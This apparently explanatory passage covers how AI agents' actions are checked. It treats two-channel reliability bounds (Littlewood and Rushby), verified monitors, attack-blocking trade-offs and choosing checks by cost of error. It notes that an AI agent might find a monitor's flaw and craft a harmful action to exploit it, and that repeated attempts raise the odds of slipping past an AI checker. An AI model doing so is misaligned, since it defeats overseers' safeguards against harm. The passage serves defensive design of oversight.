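FORGE can make an agent less useful. In a larger set of attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. FORGE assumes that anything an agent has read may have influenced its next action, which probably explains some of the loss. The results were better with precise business rules. On simulated airline customer service, the agent's average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because an agent that tried to break a rule got an explanation and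 could correct itself.

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies vehicles steered by small neural networks. The vehicles had been proved safe under certain assumptions, such as how accurate the sensors were. While a vehicle runs, separate monitors estimate the chance that each assumption still holds. If two independent assumptions have a 95% and a 90% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is about 86%. When the combined chance drops too low, the vehicle can switch to a simpler backup controller or ask a person for help.

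### When one of two checks may be perfect

Two AI checkers often miss the same errors, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss an error. Multiplying is valid in a special case, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012) introduce in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* with the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. It has two protection systems, or channels, and either can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The other is so simple that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs.

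Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*A be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the reactor needs to shut down, and let *p*B be the chance that B is imperfect. Both channels have to fail for the system to fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore:

*P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p*A *× p*B

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

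The same reasoning can apply to an AI agent. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 1% of harmful actions, a small verified monitor has a 10% chance of containing any flaw that matters, and either can block an action. The chance that a harmful action gets past both is at most 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

To see why multiplying works here, suppose the reviewer misses ten of 1,000 harmful actions because they are unusually hard to recognise. There is a 90% chance that the monitor is perfect and blocks all ten, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and, in the worst case, misses all ten. On average, one action in 1,000 would then get past both. A second AI reviewer that also misses 1% might miss the same ten actions. The two reviewers together would then miss ten in 1,000, whereas multiplying their miss rates would predict one in 10,000.

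Whether the monitor is perfect doesn't depend on which action comes next. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing a ball from each of two urns. One urn holds all the situations that A could face, and the other holds all the programs that B's developers could have written. The colour of one ball doesn't affect the colour of the other.

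The 0.001 is an average. Of 1,000 harmful actions, most likely none will get through, but there is a 10% chance that up to about ten will.

### What counts as imperfect

A proof doesn't make *p*B zero. Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect channel as one that never violates the safety requirements as they should have been written, so a monitor that correctly enforces the wrong rule is imperfect. In the earlier example, a specification that had passed claimcheck still had about a 4% chance of being unfaithful, so a monitor built from it would have a *p*B of about 0.04 even with a flawless proof. With the same AI reviewer, the bound would be 0.01 × 0.04, or one in 2,500.

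If both checks rely on the same misunderstanding, they can fail together. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, *C*, the chance of a fault common to both channels:

*P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p*A *× p*B

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person who instructed the AI reviewer and wrote the monitor's rules misunderstood the request. The bound then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and improving the proof further would hardly reduce it.

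Reading errors can't go into *p*B. FormalJudge may extract the right facts from one record and the wrong ones from the next, so it has a miss rate and can't be the possibly perfect channel. The same is true of a monitor that judges from a message's wording whether it "contains sensitive data". A monitor that compares a file's path with a fixed list is a better candidate for that channel.

Multiplying also assumes that A is no more likely to fail when B has a flaw. That is reasonable for a reactor, which doesn't choose the situations it gets into, but an AI agent might find the monitor's flaw and design a harmful action to exploit it. If the agent can also fool the AI reviewer every time, *p*A becomes 1 and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.1, which is the chance that the monitor has a flaw.

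A monitor can also do harm by intervening when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. Its monitoring software treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and so as a sign of an electronic fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the software triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to regain control. The monitor did what its designers had specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect.

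### Uncertainty about both numbers

The bound depends on the true values of *p*A and *p*B, which people have to estimate in practice. The estimates may also be linked, because seeing A fail in a test might make an assessor suspect that the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows what an assessor can conclude without knowing how the two estimates are linked. The assessor multiplies the two claimed limits and adds the doubts about them. For example, someone who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 0.01 and 95% confident that *p*B is below 0.1 has a 5% doubt about each, so they can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure rate is below 0.001.

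This doesn't mean that the chance of failure on the next occasion is below 0.001. In the worst case, the two 5% doubts coincide, and the system is then certain to fail. Allowing for that gives:

*0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051*

The bound is about 5%, or 50 times the simple product. It is very cautious, and an assessor who can rule out extreme values of *p*A and *p*B gets a tighter one. If they are certain that *p*A is at most 0.1 and *p*B at most 0.5, the last term becomes 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, and the bound falls to about 0.35%.

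Ordinary tests aren't much help with *p*B. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long run without failures may mean a program is perfect or that it fails very rarely. In the worst case, even an endless run of successes doesn't raise confidence in perfection. They suggest the weaker claim that the channel fails so rarely that it probably never will in its working life. For a reactor that needs to shut down about 100 times in 50 years, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures. An AI monitor that makes thousands of decisions a day would need a far lower rate, so its developers need a proof or a design simple enough to examine in full.

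### Choosing a check

Someone choosing a check can start by listing the requirements for the output or action and marking the parts they can state exactly. They can then consider how bad a missed error would be and whether anyone could undo it.

| What can be specified | Errors are cheap or easy to undo | Errors are costly or permanent |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | Tests or a fixed rule in ordinary code | A proof, with a careful check of the specification |
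| Part of it | A fixed rule for that part and an AI checker for the rest | A verified monitor for that part, and a person's approval for the rest |
| None of it | An AI checker with measured error rates | A person's decision, with an AI checker to point out possible faults |

The next step is to estimate how many errors will get past the AI checker in the decisions left to it. Suppose a travel company's AI makes 10,000 bookings for customers who want a quiet hotel. "Quiet" has no exact definition, so an AI checker reads the reviews. If 200 of the bookings are for noisy hotels and the checker misses 15% of them, about 30 customers get a noisy room. The company may accept that. If the customers needed a hotel that could store their medicine safely, 30 failures would be far too many, and a person should call each hotel.

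The last step is to count how many attempts the AI gets. In a town with no quiet hotels, an AI with one attempt has a 15% chance of getting a noisy hotel past the checker. Ten independent attempts raise the chance to about 80%. The company could limit the number of attempts, or send the booking to a person after the second rejection. It should also measure the miss rate again if it trains the AI on the checker's verdicts.

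The rule about dates doesn't have this problem, because a program that compares the check-in date with the arrival date gives the same answer on the tenth attempt as on the first. If the rule requires the two dates to be equal and the program reads them correctly from the bookings, the AI can't get a wrong date through, however many times it tries.
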